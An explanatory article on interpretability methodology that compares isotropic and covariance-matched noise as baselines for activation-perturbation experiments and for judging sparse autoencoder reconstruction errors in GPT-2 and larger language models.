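# Choosing fair comparison perturbations for activation experiments in language models

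## What does a perturbation experiment measure, and why does it need a comparison?

A perturbation experiment on a language model changes one of the model's internal states partway through a computation and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers use it to find out which directions inside a model influence its output, and whether an approximation of an internal state can replace the original. Both uses require judging whether an effect is large. Any sufficiently large perturbation changes the output, so researchers have to choose another perturbation and compare its effect with the one they measured.

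Some anatomy first. A language model of the usual transformer kind splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and still the test bed for much of this work, the vector has 768 entries and the stack has twelve layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so that the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions (they leave out the rescaling steps in between):

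x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention step brings in information from other token positions, and the feed-forward step works on each position separately. Both steps add their outputs to the residual stream, so anything an experimenter adds at an early layer is still in the sum at the last layer, unless the layers in between cancel it or react to it.

### Running the experiment

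The template for most of the later work comes from an interim research report, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran GPT-2 small on ten tokens of web text and recorded the activation x at the last token, at an early layer. This is the base activation. They then picked a direction d and a length α, overwrote the base activation, and let the remaining layers finish the forward pass on the altered vector. If d is a unit vector, the overwriting step is

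x ← x + αd

and α is the distance moved. A second, undisturbed run gives the reference output. Repeating the procedure for a range of lengths turns a single effect into a curve of effect against length.

Experiments differ in details that affect the size of the measured effect. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, perturbed layer 6 at every token position, used perturbation lengths from 0 to 101, and averaged over about two million tokens. Altering every position usually produces bigger effects than altering only the last.

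Two measures of the effect dominate. The KL divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) the probability after the perturbation, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The order of the arguments is a real choice: with the original distribution first, tokens that the unperturbed model thought improbable count for little. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with original probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose that the perturbation changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is about 0.04. If the second token happens to be the one that really comes next, the model's loss (minus the log probability of the true next token) has not moved at all. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction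 errors are (empirically) pathological*, preferred KL to loss for this reason.

The other measure is the L2 distance at a late layer, which is the length of the difference between the activations of the perturbed and undisturbed runs. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) chose it in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* because KL curves tended to blur the effects of short perturbations. But L2 distance counts every change in the late activation equally, including changes that hardly affect the predictions, and its values can't be compared across models or layers.

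Comparing a thousand curves is awkward, so most experimenters reduce each one to a single number. Heimersheim and Mendel used the length at which KL passes 0.5. Giglemiani and colleagues used the step at which the L2 curve is steepest, and in another experiment the step at which it passes 20. These choices are probably harmless in most cases, but a low threshold and a high one can rank the same two directions differently if their curves cross.

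Adding αd generally changes the activation's length as well as its direction. Giglemiani and colleagues added perturbations of length up to 50 to activations with a typical length of 56. A perturbation of length 50 at right angles to an activation of length 56 produces a vector of length 75, about a third longer than typical, and some of the measured effect could come from the extra length alone. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, met a related problem when they tried straight paths. Many models rescale the stream before each layer uses it, so the layer's contribution stops growing while the activation keeps growing, and for very long vectors the layers do little more than add a constant.

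The remedy is a norm-preserving perturbation, which rotates the activation and keeps its length (its norm). First remove from d whatever part of it runs along x, and scale the remainder to length one; call the result u. Then

x(θ) = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and θ is the angle of rotation. Since u is at right angles to x, the new vector has length ‖x‖ at every angle. The distance moved is 2‖x‖ sin(θ/2), so a rotation of 60° carries the activation exactly as far as its own length, and 180° takes it to the opposite point of the sphere. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, point out a consequence of the formula that is easy to miss: the displacement includes −(1 − cos θ)x. The rotation moves the activation towards u and also takes away part of what was there, half of it by 60°. For small angles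 the subtraction is negligible.

Additive perturbations remain the natural choice when the vector being tested has its own length, as reconstruction errors do. Where both methods are available, it makes sense to run both. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) did this and reports that its main comparison on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model came out the same way under either method.

### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

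Much of the argument over comparisons concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or a closing bracket.

The SAE has two halves. The encoder maps the activation to a long list of latent values,

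a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

where σ is a function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, that leaves most entries of a at exactly zero. The decoder turns the list back into an activation,

x̂ = b_dec + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

where wᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and b_dec a constant offset. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus, in the standard version, a penalty on the sum of the latent values, which pushes the network to use few of them. According to Zhang and colleagues the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. Gurnee's had 32 times as many, which for GPT-2 small comes to 24,576 latents. The average number active on a token goes by the name L0, and for several of the SAEs that Lee and Heimersheim tested it was around 30.

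Thirty-odd directions will not exactly reconstruct a 768-dimensional vector x, so the reconstruction x̂ has an error, e = x̂ − x. To test whether this error matters, researchers replace x with x̂ in the model, finish the forward pass, and measure how much worse the predictions get. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists several groups that use this test as a benchmark. The concern behind it, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is that even small errors can accumulate and make the computation diverge from the original model's.

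Splicing is a perturbation experiment because x̂ can be written as x + e, where the direction of the perturbation is e scaled to length one and its length is ‖e‖. By calling SAE errors "pathological", Gurnee claimed that a push in the direction of e does much more harm than a push of the same length in a random direction. An SAE's decoder directions wᵢ can also be tested as perturbation directions.

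### Effect sizes and null distributions

If someone splices in a reconstruction and gets a KL divergence of 0.1, they can't conclude much from that number alone.

The length of a perturbation has no fixed meaning, because the typical distance between real activations varies by layer. Heimersheim and Mendel put this distance at about 50 near the start of GPT-2 small, while Lee and Heimersheim measured an average of 81.59 at layer 6. A perturbation of length 40 therefore covers most of the distance to another real activation at the early layer, but only about half of it at layer 6. Responses vary even more than lengths. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried using one threshold for all directions in their larger models, but had to abandon it because the most responsive direction produced up to about 70 times the KL response of the least responsive. Some directions never reached the threshold,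 and others crossed it almost immediately. The scale of the L2 response also varied widely between prompts.

The standard solution, taken from statistics, is to draw many comparison perturbations that lack the property under test, apply them to the same base activation at the same length, and record their effects. These effects form the null distribution. The tested perturbation's effect needs an explanation if it lies far out in the tail of this distribution, but not if it lies near the middle. The full distribution is more informative than its average, because an effect twice the average is unusual if the comparison effects cluster tightly but ordinary if they vary widely. Lee and Heimersheim mostly compared averages and listed this as one of their limitations.

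Every null distribution corresponds to a hypothesis, and it helps to state it explicitly. For isotropic noise, where every direction in activation space is equally likely, the hypothesis is that the SAE's error does no more harm than a push of the same length in a direction chosen with no knowledge of the model. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the error's direction is unusual among all possible directions. It does not show that the SAE has made a strange mistake, because many directions computed from real activations might be unusual in the same way. For covariance-matched noise, meaning random vectors that vary most where real activations vary most, the hypothesis is that the error does no more harm than a push with the same broad statistics as the activations. The same data can reject one of these hypotheses without rejecting the other.

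The comparison should share every relevant property with the perturbation under test except the one that the claim is about. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built such a control for contrastive directions. A contrastive direction for gender is the average difference between activations on pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For the control, they took the same kind of average over 30 pairs of activations, but paired the prompts at random. Both directions are averages of differences between real activations, but only the contrastive one comes from pairs that consistently differ in a chosen concept. If the model responds more strongly to the contrastive direction than to this control, the concept is a plausible explanation, which it would not be if the comparison were isotropic noise.

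SAE errors have no equally clear comparison, because "pathological" is a vaguer property than "about gender", and the experimenter has to decide what an error would look like without it.

### Varying the direction and varying the starting point

Researchers use random vectors for two separate jobs, and it is easy to mix them up.

One use of a perturbation experiment is to test whether the output is more sensitive to a particular direction than to ordinary ones. The experimenter keeps the real base activation fixed and varies the direction of the push (towards another real activation, along an SAE error, or along noise), so the null distribution is over directions. The dispute over SAE errors is about this kind of sensitivity.

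The other use of a comparison is to test the starting point. The kind of noise stays fixed, while some runs start from a real activation and others from an artificial one. The null distribution is then a distribution over starting points, and the experiment tests whether real activations are unusually robust to the noise.

The confusion arises because the same random vector can be either the target of a perturbation or its starting point. Heimersheim and Mendel drew vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. They pushed real activations towards these vectors in their test of directions, and started from the vectors in their test of places. Giglemiani and colleagues used artificial activations assembled from SAE latents in both roles. A vector that works in one role may not work in the other, because it may lie in an ordinary direction from a real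 activation and still be an odd starting point.

The second job exists because of the activation plateau, a region around an activation where perturbations change later layers only slightly. Past the edge of this region, the change rises steeply.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, describe a similar idea as stable regions with sensitive boundaries. Plateaus also explain why experimenters tend to perturb early layers and measure at late ones. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found in GPT-2 Large that plateaus get flatter and their edges sharper as more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement.

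Real activations are not spread evenly over all directions. Giglemiani and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.42 between two real activations in GPT-2 small, taking the SAE's decoder offset as the origin (a cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). If directions were evenly spread, the average would be zero, and in 768 dimensions a single pair would rarely fall outside the range −0.1 to 0.1. Isotropic noise therefore mostly pushes activations in directions along which real activations may hardly vary.

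The choice of comparison can change how unusual an SAE error's effect looks. In an invented example, the error has length 20, and splicing in the reconstruction produces a KL divergence of 0.10. A hundred isotropic perturbations of length 20 from the same base activation produce an average KL divergence of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.06, so the error's effect is more than three times their average and larger than any of them. A hundred covariance-matched perturbations of the same length average 0.09, and 38 of them produce a larger KL divergence than the error.

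## Why did SAE errors look pathological next to isotropic noise?

Gurnee, a doctoral student at MIT, published the isotropic-noise half of that comparison on 29 March 2024, using measurements from GPT-2 small. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers share informal results.

The main experiment used twelve SAEs that Joseph Bloom had released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. They were good by the usual benchmark. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 on ordinary text, and when one of Bloom's reconstructions replaced the original activations, the loss was between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on the layer.

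Gurnee ran the model on 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about two million tokens in all, and replaced the activations at every position of one layer at a time. For each activation x he took the distance to its reconstruction, ε = ‖x̂ − x‖, and drew a random point at the same distance:

x_rand = x + εr

where r is isotropic noise scaled to length one. The reconstruction and the random point lie on the same sphere around x, so distance can't explain a difference between their effects. In the residual stream the average KL divergence for the reconstruction was 2.2 to 4.5 times the average for the random point, depending on the layer. The increase in loss was two to four times as large. A few disastrous tokens could have produced averages like these, but his histograms showed the whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards.

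### What the controls excluded

An SAE reconstruction differs from the original activation in length and angle as well as distance. Gurnee tested these differences with four substitutions in addition to the reconstruction.

| Vector put in place of x | What it has in common with the reconstruction | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random point at distance ε | Distance from x | Well below the reconstruction's |
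| Random vector at the same angle to x | Cosine similarity with x | About the same as for the random point |
| x rescaled to the length of x̂ | Length | Almost zero |
| x̂ rescaled to the length of x | Direction | Slightly above the reconstruction's |

The rescaled x tested for shrinkage, a known defect of SAEs. The training penalty on latent values pushes those values down, which makes reconstructions too short. But shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect, probably because GPT-2 rescales the stream before each layer.

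Stretching the reconstruction x̂ to the full length of the original activation x made the results slightly worse, because it moved x̂ further from x. If x̂ points at an angle φ to x, it is closest to x when its length is ‖x‖ cos φ. A network that minimises squared distance should therefore produce vectors somewhat shorter than the originals.

This control tested only for proportional shrinkage, in which the penalty shrinks all active latents by the same factor and one overall correction would repair most of the damage. In the comments, a researcher who had proposed retraining the scale of the latents to undo shrinkage pointed out that correcting the overall length isn't quite the same thing. Gurnee agreed that the penalty might instead shrink some latents more than others. The scale factors in the commenter's work varied by up to a factor of two, so Gurnee thought uneven shrinkage was the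 more likely reason that retraining helped. Uneven shrinkage changes the direction of the reconstruction, and none of the substitutions ruled it out.

The angle-matched vectors control for a difference in angle that remains after matching distance. A random displacement in 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to x, while an SAE error partly points back along x because the reconstruction is shorter than x. The reconstruction and a random point at the same distance therefore make slightly different angles with x. For example, if the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with x, an angle of about 26°, and the length that minimizes its distance from x, the random point lies at about 24°. This small gap fits Gurnee's finding that both kinds of random vector gave nearly the same KL divergence. He used the distance-matched kind from then on.

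The last suspected cause was altering every position at once. SAE errors at neighbouring tokens may resemble one another, whereas Gurnee drew the random vectors independently. This could matter a lot because attention averages information over positions. If a later token attends equally to a hundred earlier ones, averaging shrinks independent noise to about a tenth of its length but doesn't shrink an error that all hundred share.

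To test this, he altered only token 32 in each of 16,000 contexts and tracked the KL divergence over the next tokens. The effects were smaller overall, but the reconstruction still produced more than twice the KL divergence of the random point at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 in layer 11, where little computation remains to carry an effect from one position to the next. The gap therefore exists even without errors compounding across positions, though compounding may widen it.

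### How the gap varied from token to token

One random draw per token is little evidence of how unusual a particular reconstruction is. Gurnee therefore chose individual tokens at position 48 in their contexts and drew 500 random points around each token's layer 6 activation. The effects of these points gave him a null distribution for each token, so he could measure how many standard deviations the effect of the SAE's reconstruction was from the mean.

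The results varied widely. Many reconstructions had about the effect expected from the random draws, and many others were much worse. An average ratio describes such data poorly. If half the reconstructions in a layer did as much damage as noise and the other half did five times as much, the average ratio would be three (assuming the noise was equally harmful everywhere), but no token would have a ratio near three.

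This seems to conflict with the histograms, in which the whole distribution had shifted. Part of the reason may be that the histograms came from runs that altered every position, so even a well-reconstructed token was affected by errors at its neighbours.

Gurnee found little pattern in the bad cases. The gap varied with the token's position in the context and correlated weakly with the number of active latents. It was larger where the reconstruction was worse, as one would expect. The strongest correlations were between layers, with tokens that had a large gap at one layer tending to have a large gap at others. So some contexts are hard for all of these SAEs, although Bloom trained a separate one for each layer.

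The twenty tokens with the highest average gap at layer 6 looked rare, and a commenter suggested that the model might know little about them. Gurnee had considered the same explanation but thought the pattern was mostly an illusion. Averages over a few occurrences are noisy, so rare tokens are overrepresented at both ends of any such ranking. The correlation between a token's frequency and its gap was about zero.

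### Attention outputs and a partial replication

Gurnee repeated the basic experiment on SAEs that another group had trained on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads. These SAEs did only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as the random vector, and shrinkage accounted for more of the difference than it had in the residual stream.

He had expected a smaller gap because replacing one layer's contribution changes much less than replacing the whole running sum. That explains why the effects would be smaller, but it doesn't obviously explain a smaller ratio between the effects of SAE errors and random noise, because the random vector also replaces only that one contribution and is the same distance from the original. The ratio would shrink only if it depended on the size of the disturbance.

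A commenter ran a comparison similar to Gurnee's on the attention and feed-forward outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and of Pythia-70M, a small open model, using random vectors that matched the cosine similarity of the reconstruction. Unlike in Gurnee's result, the random vectors had a very large effect at the attention output of GPT-2's layer 0. The commenter's SAE was also worse there, with a KL divergence of 0.46, higher than for Gurnee's. The commenter thought both results were right. The random vectors in the replication were further from the original activation, at a low cosine similarity where the damage rises steeply, and that layer was unusually fragile anyway.

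The commenter hypothesized that SAEs do better than noise when the reconstruction is poor and worse when it is good. The replication covered no residual-stream activations, so it does not test Gurnee's main result. But it suggests that the claim "SAE errors are three times as bad as noise" is incomplete unless it specifies the distance.

### Explanations offered at the time

Gurnee said he did not know the cause. His first hypothesis was that isotropic noise might be an unfairly mild baseline, because activation space is not isotropic. He imagined a space of 1,000 dimensions in which activations use only 500 and the model mostly ignores the rest. Half of the squared length of isotropic noise would fall in the other 500. Since the KL divergence caused by a small perturbation grows roughly with the square of its length, this alone would make the noise look about half as harmful as an equally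 long error confined to the dimensions in use.

The gap should shrink or vanish once the noise favours the directions in which real activations vary. Several readers leaned this way. One asked whether this might simply be the answer, and another thought it more likely that equal-length noise was an unfair comparison for some reason than that SAEs were fundamentally broken.

A different explanation puts the fault in the SAE. Its training penalty makes every active latent costly, so it may leave out features that are active on most tokens, or that usually appear in groups. Gurnee's example was the position of a token in its context. GPT-2 small encodes position in about twenty dimensions, so by his reckoning an SAE needs about twenty active latents to reconstruct position alone. Bloom's SAE for the first layer had an average of five. (It could economise by giving each position its own latent,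 but then it would spend part of its dictionary on a list of positions.)

The same problem arises when related features activate together. A mention of Central Park might also activate features for New York City, the state and the country, and an SAE will drop some of them to stay sparse. The model may tolerate isotropic noise, which changes every feature slightly, better than it tolerates losing some features entirely.

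If this is right, a weaker penalty or a larger dictionary should narrow the gap. The weak correlation with the number of active latents supports this only slightly, because that number and reconstruction quality vary together. When a commenter proposed that reconstructions might be missing whole features, Gurnee replied that something like this was probably happening, but that the cause could also be too little capacity. His other possible explanations included features that no sum of directions can capture, too little training, and some quirk of GPT-2.

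Jake Mendel, who later worked with Heimersheim on the GPT-2 report, argued in a comment that the gap might be tentative evidence for SAEs. He warned that he had thought about it for less than ten minutes, but the argument is good. Suppose later layers use an activation by taking its dot product with many fixed directions, one for each feature they need. A model with more features than dimensions can't keep all these directions at right angles, so the features interfere and the model has to filter out the interference, perhaps by treating any dot product below a threshold as zero.

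In 768 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 20 changes the dot product with each feature direction by about 20/√768, or 0.7. An error of length 20 along a single feature direction changes that feature's dot product by 20, and one spread evenly over thirty nearly perpendicular feature directions changes each by about 3.7. If the threshold lies between 0.7 and 3.7, the model suppresses the noise but not the SAE's error. An SAE that had learned the right directions but got their values slightly wrong would then do more damage than noise, because its errors would lie along those directions.

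Mendel predicted from this that a map of the KL divergence over a small sphere around x would have spikes in the feature directions. Mendel also predicted that slightly changing the values of the already active latents would do more damage than adding random noise of the same length to the reconstruction.

Gurnee called it a great comment but didn't think it fitted the 500-draw test. He read the theory as implying that the reconstruction should always lie in the tail of the null distribution and that the random draws should differ little from one another. But many reconstructions lay near the middle, which counts against the simple version of the theory, in which every SAE error runs along feature directions. Mendel had already limited his claim to an SAE with perfect decoder directions and imperfect latent values, and was less sure what to expect when both are wrong. A real SAE presumably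 makes both kinds of error, in proportions that vary from token to token, so the gap would vary too. This version of the theory fits the results, but the 500-draw test is much less able to refute it.

### From non-random to pathological

What the gap means for an SAE's quality depends on which of these explanations is right. Gurnee recommended reporting the KL divergence of random points alongside that of the reconstruction, and trying to train SAEs that close the gap. That goal is sensible if SAEs drop common features. But if Mendel is right, a small gap could mean that the SAE has missed the model's feature directions, and training towards it could make the dictionary worse.

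Gurnee did establish that the errors of these SAEs in GPT-2 small's residual stream are not isotropic noise. A later paper, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, supports this with a different test. It reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, which would be impossible if the errors were noise drawn independently of the activation.

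Any perturbation that keeps to the directions a model uses might have a larger effect than isotropic noise by the same factor, so this gap doesn't yet show that SAE errors are pathological. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the errors no longer looked pathologically high against a better baseline. Gurnee had seen this possibility, and the first item on his list of future work was to check that the result replicated in other SAEs and that the random baseline was sensible.

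## How is covariance-matched noise built, and what does it correct?

Gurnee's imagined activation space, with 500 dimensions in use and 500 idle, suggests drawing noise that varies where real activations vary. The covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, describes that variation. In d dimensions it is a d × d table whose diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together. Noise with this covariance puts little of its length in directions that real activations hardly use.

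### Building the noise

The recipe takes a few lines of code:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and save the activations at the layer under test. Giglemiani and colleagues used 32,000.
2. Compute their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ.
3. Find a matrix L such that LLᵀ = Σ.
4. Draw z, a list of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, and form g = Lz.
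5. Rescale g to the required length ε, so that δ = εg/‖g‖.

The average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average of ggᵀ is LLᵀ, which is Σ. Principal components make this easier to picture. They are perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d along which the activations vary without correlation, with variances λ₁, …, λ_d. One valid way to form g is

g = √λ₁ z₁v₁ + √λ₂ z₂v₂ + … + √λ_d z_d v_d

so a component with a hundred times the variance of another gets, on average, ten times the length.

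A draw used as an artificial activation, either as a starting point or a target, should include the mean μ and keep its natural length, so it is μ + Lz without step 5. A perturbation direction should leave μ out, because including it would add the same push to every draw when the sample is meant to cover many directions.

Subtracting one artificial activation from another removes the mean automatically:

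(μ + Lz₁) − (μ + Lz₂) = L(z₁ − z₂)

After rescaling, this has the same distribution as Lz, so the mixture directions that Lee and Heimersheim made from pairs of Gaussian vectors are equivalent to the noise from this recipe.

Covariance-matched noise can also be approximated without estimating Σ, because the difference between two randomly chosen real activations has covariance 2Σ whatever their distribution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim noted that their controls, built from randomly paired prompts, inherit the activations' covariance in this way. Each control is an average of thirty differences, which also pushes the distribution towards a Gaussian, so these controls should be close to covariance-matched noise.

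### The expected effect of a small perturbation

The KL divergence is zero when the perturbation is zero and can never be negative. It therefore has a minimum there, and its first-order term vanishes. What remains for a small perturbation δ is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the vector of original next-token probabilities, J contains the derivatives of the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) with respect to the activation, and F is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the activation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that F is exactly the second derivative of the KL divergence at zero, even though computing it takes only first derivatives of the network.

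The quantity δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A perturbation that raises every logit equally has no effect. In the earlier three-token example, where the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 became 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, half this variance is 0.033 and the exact KL divergence is 0.040, so the approximation is already somewhat low for a change of that size.

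To get the average effect of a kind of noise, only the average of δδᵀ is needed. For isotropic noise of length ε that average is (ε²/d) times the identity matrix, and for covariance-matched noise it is about ε²Σ/tr(Σ), where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Therefore

isotropic noise: average KL ≈ ε² tr(F) / 2d

covariance-matched noise: average KL ≈ ε² tr(FΣ) / 2tr(Σ)

The model's sensitivity along principal component i is vᵢᵀFvᵢ. The average effect of isotropic noise weights these sensitivities equally, while that of covariance-matched noise weights them by variance. Covariance-matched noise therefore has the larger average effect exactly when sensitivity and variance correlate positively across the components. If the model were equally sensitive along every component, matching the covariance would not change the average effect, and if it were most sensitive where activations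 hardly vary, matching would reduce it.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, gives an idea of the size. Suppose that an activation space has 100 dimensions. Ten of them hold 80% of the variance and have sensitivity 1, and the other ninety hold 20% and have sensitivity 0.1. Then

isotropic noise: (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.19

covariance-matched noise: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82

The ratio is 4.3. (Rescaling every draw to the same length, as in step 5, lowers the exact second figure to about 0.80.) Gurnee's ratios for SAE reconstructions ranged from 2.2 to 4.5. This example uses numbers chosen for convenience, so it can't explain his result, but it shows that a moderate alignment between variance and sensitivity would produce a gap of that size without an SAE.

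A more principled objection to isotropic noise is that it also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, stresses that a model's input–output behaviour doesn't single out any coordinate system for its activations. Stretching some directions of the activation space and undoing the stretch in the next layer leaves that behaviour unchanged, but noise that was isotropic before the stretch is no longer isotropic after it. The covariance stretches along with the activations, and tr(FΣ) keeps its value. Covariance-matched noise therefore depends less on the choice of coordinates, although some dependence remains because step 5 measures length in the model's existing coordinates.

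### Are models sensitive where their activations vary?

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel compared isotropic and covariance-matched noise in GPT-2 small. They perturbed real activations at an early layer, either in isotropic directions or towards random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations. The model was much less sensitive to perturbations in the isotropic directions, though they showed this only with example curves and did not report a ratio. They used the covariance-matched vectors for the rest of their report.

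Lee and Heimersheim's experiment is stronger because they averaged over far more tokens and their covariance-matched directions contained none of the base activation, which could have confounded the earlier comparison. These directions again changed the output more than isotropic ones, though the pattern was less clear in individual curves than in the averages.

For current models, the evidence is indirect. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) computed the sensitivity matrix F at several depths of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured the effective number of sensitive directions with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the sums run over the eigenvalues λ of F. The medians were between 23 and 47, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the dimensions. Isotropic noise puts only about that share of its squared length into the subspace spanned by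 those directions.

This concentration also determines how much the effects of isotropic draws should vary. In the quadratic approximation, their standard deviation is about √(2/D) of their mean, where D is the participation ratio, or effective number of directions. With D = 25, that is 28%, so an effect at three times the isotropic average would lie far outside the null distribution.

Whether covariance-matched noise fares better depends on how much the sensitive subspace overlaps with the high-variance one. Shafran and Geva offer indirect evidence from 50 concepts. For each concept, they took the difference between the mean activations on text that expressed it and on neutral text. These directions had 90% more "capacity" than isotropic ones. Capacity is the square root of vᵀFv, so 90% more capacity means roughly 3.6 times the KL divergence at equal length. But these directions were chosen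 to represent concepts, and random noise with the same covariance could have less capacity.

Two other results from 2026 are evidence against a simple alignment between variance and sensitivity. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, added a little noise to GPT-2 along one principal component at a time and reported roughly uniform sensitivity across all 768. If sensitivity were uniform, the two averages above would be equal, and Lee and Heimersheim should have found no difference. Salfati's averaging over tokens can't explain the conflict, because Lee and Heimersheim averaged too, and the average KL divergence over tokens depends on F only through its average.

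The measurements also differed in other ways. Salfati added noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's length and measured the average change in next-token log-probability, in which increases and decreases may cancel. Lee and Heimersheim measured KL divergence directly and used perturbations closer in length to SAE errors, so their result is the better guide to this question. Salfati's paper is a single-author company preprint with a calibration set of only 8,192 tokens.

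The second result concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that trained steering vectors had 1% to 2% of their squared length in the top tenth of the principal components. Isotropic vectors would have about 10% there, and covariance-matched noise presumably far more, since those components hold much of the variance. So at least some vectors that change a model's behaviour lie mostly in directions where activations vary little. The paper also notes that the small part in the top components could still account for much of the effect if the model is very sensitive to it.

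High variance is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to sensitivity. Anyone who can compute F for a model could check whether high-variance directions tend to be more sensitive at a given layer by comparing tr(F)/d with tr(FΣ)/tr(Σ).

### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic formula predicts KL divergence accurately for small perturbations. Picozzi tested it on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using eleven models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

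Shafran and Geva tested longer perturbations, with 64 isotropic directions at fourteen lengths from 0.3 to 128, and report that the prediction still tracked the measurements closely. This result supports the prediction less strongly for covariance-matched noise, because an isotropic perturbation of length 128 in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions has a component of only about 11 in a given 25-dimensional subspace. Noise concentrated in the sensitive subspace would go beyond the tested range at a much shorter total length.

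The quadratic law fails most clearly on plateaus. In Heimersheim and Mendel's examples, the KL divergence barely moved until the activation had rotated by about 40° and then rose steeply. Under the quadratic law, doubling the perturbation's length quadruples the KL divergence. That curve also looks flat near zero, so the flat start alone doesn't contradict the law, but the long plateau followed by a steep rise does. A matrix computed at the base activation describes only the response there, so it can't be used to locate the edge of the plateau.

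The formula may still approximate how random directions combine. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations to the edge of the plateau along mixtures of two directions. For random directions and principal components, the edge was close to an ellipse, as a quadratic form predicts. However, the matrix that defines this ellipse need not be the F of the base activation.

### What the Gaussian leaves unmatched

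A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, but real activations have much more structure. For small perturbations, the average effect depends only on the average of δδᵀ, so two kinds of noise with the same second moments have the same average effect even if their distributions otherwise differ. This assumes that the draws are independent of the base activation, and it ignores a small correction for rescaling. The result is consistent with Lee and Heimersheim's finding that Gaussian noise and differences of real activations had almost the same average effect when neither contained the base activation.

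Properties of the activation distribution beyond its mean and covariance matter for long perturbations and for the spread of the null distribution. Giglemiani and colleagues pushed real activations towards other real activations and towards Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance, and recorded where the late-layer response was steepest. On average, it was steepest at a perturbation length of about 21 for real targets and 26 for Gaussian ones, although both kinds of target were about 40 away. Matching the second moments was evidently not enough to make Gaussian targets behave like real ones. It is harder to judge how much of the gap comes from the target alone, because both directions also subtract the base activation.

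Sparsity is most likely what covariance-matched noise lacks. Suppose that activations along some direction are 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of about 1. Gaussian noise with that standard deviation practically never reaches 5. If later layers respond only to values above 5, real activations sometimes trigger the response, but the noise almost never does. The same example illustrates heavy tails, which are rare values far larger than the standard deviation would suggest.

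Heimersheim and Mendel supposed that a real activation consists of perhaps a hundred active features out of some 20,000, while random noise activates many of them slightly. To check this, they fed random directions into an SAE's encoder. The number of active latents ranged from 10 to 20,000 with a peak around 30, which isn't clearly different from ordinary text. They doubted that the encoder was the right tool for this test.

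Real activations may also form clusters, as Lee and Heimersheim suspected. If half the text is English prose and half is code, the gap between the two groups adds a lot of variance to Σ along the axis that joins them. Many draws from a Gaussian with that covariance fall between the groups, where there may be no real activations. This is a bigger problem when the Gaussian vectors are used as starting points than when they only set the direction of a short push.

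The most serious problem for the argument about SAE errors is that Σ is pooled over all the text in the sample, whereas F is specific to one activation. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive subspace changes with the context. Noise drawn independently of the activation can't follow those changes, but an SAE's error could, because it depends on the activation. An error that tends to point in the directions where the model is sensitive at that token would do more damage than covariance-matched noise, even if the two had identical covariance. A larger effect than this noise could therefore come from a dependence on the input that many harmless vectors might share.

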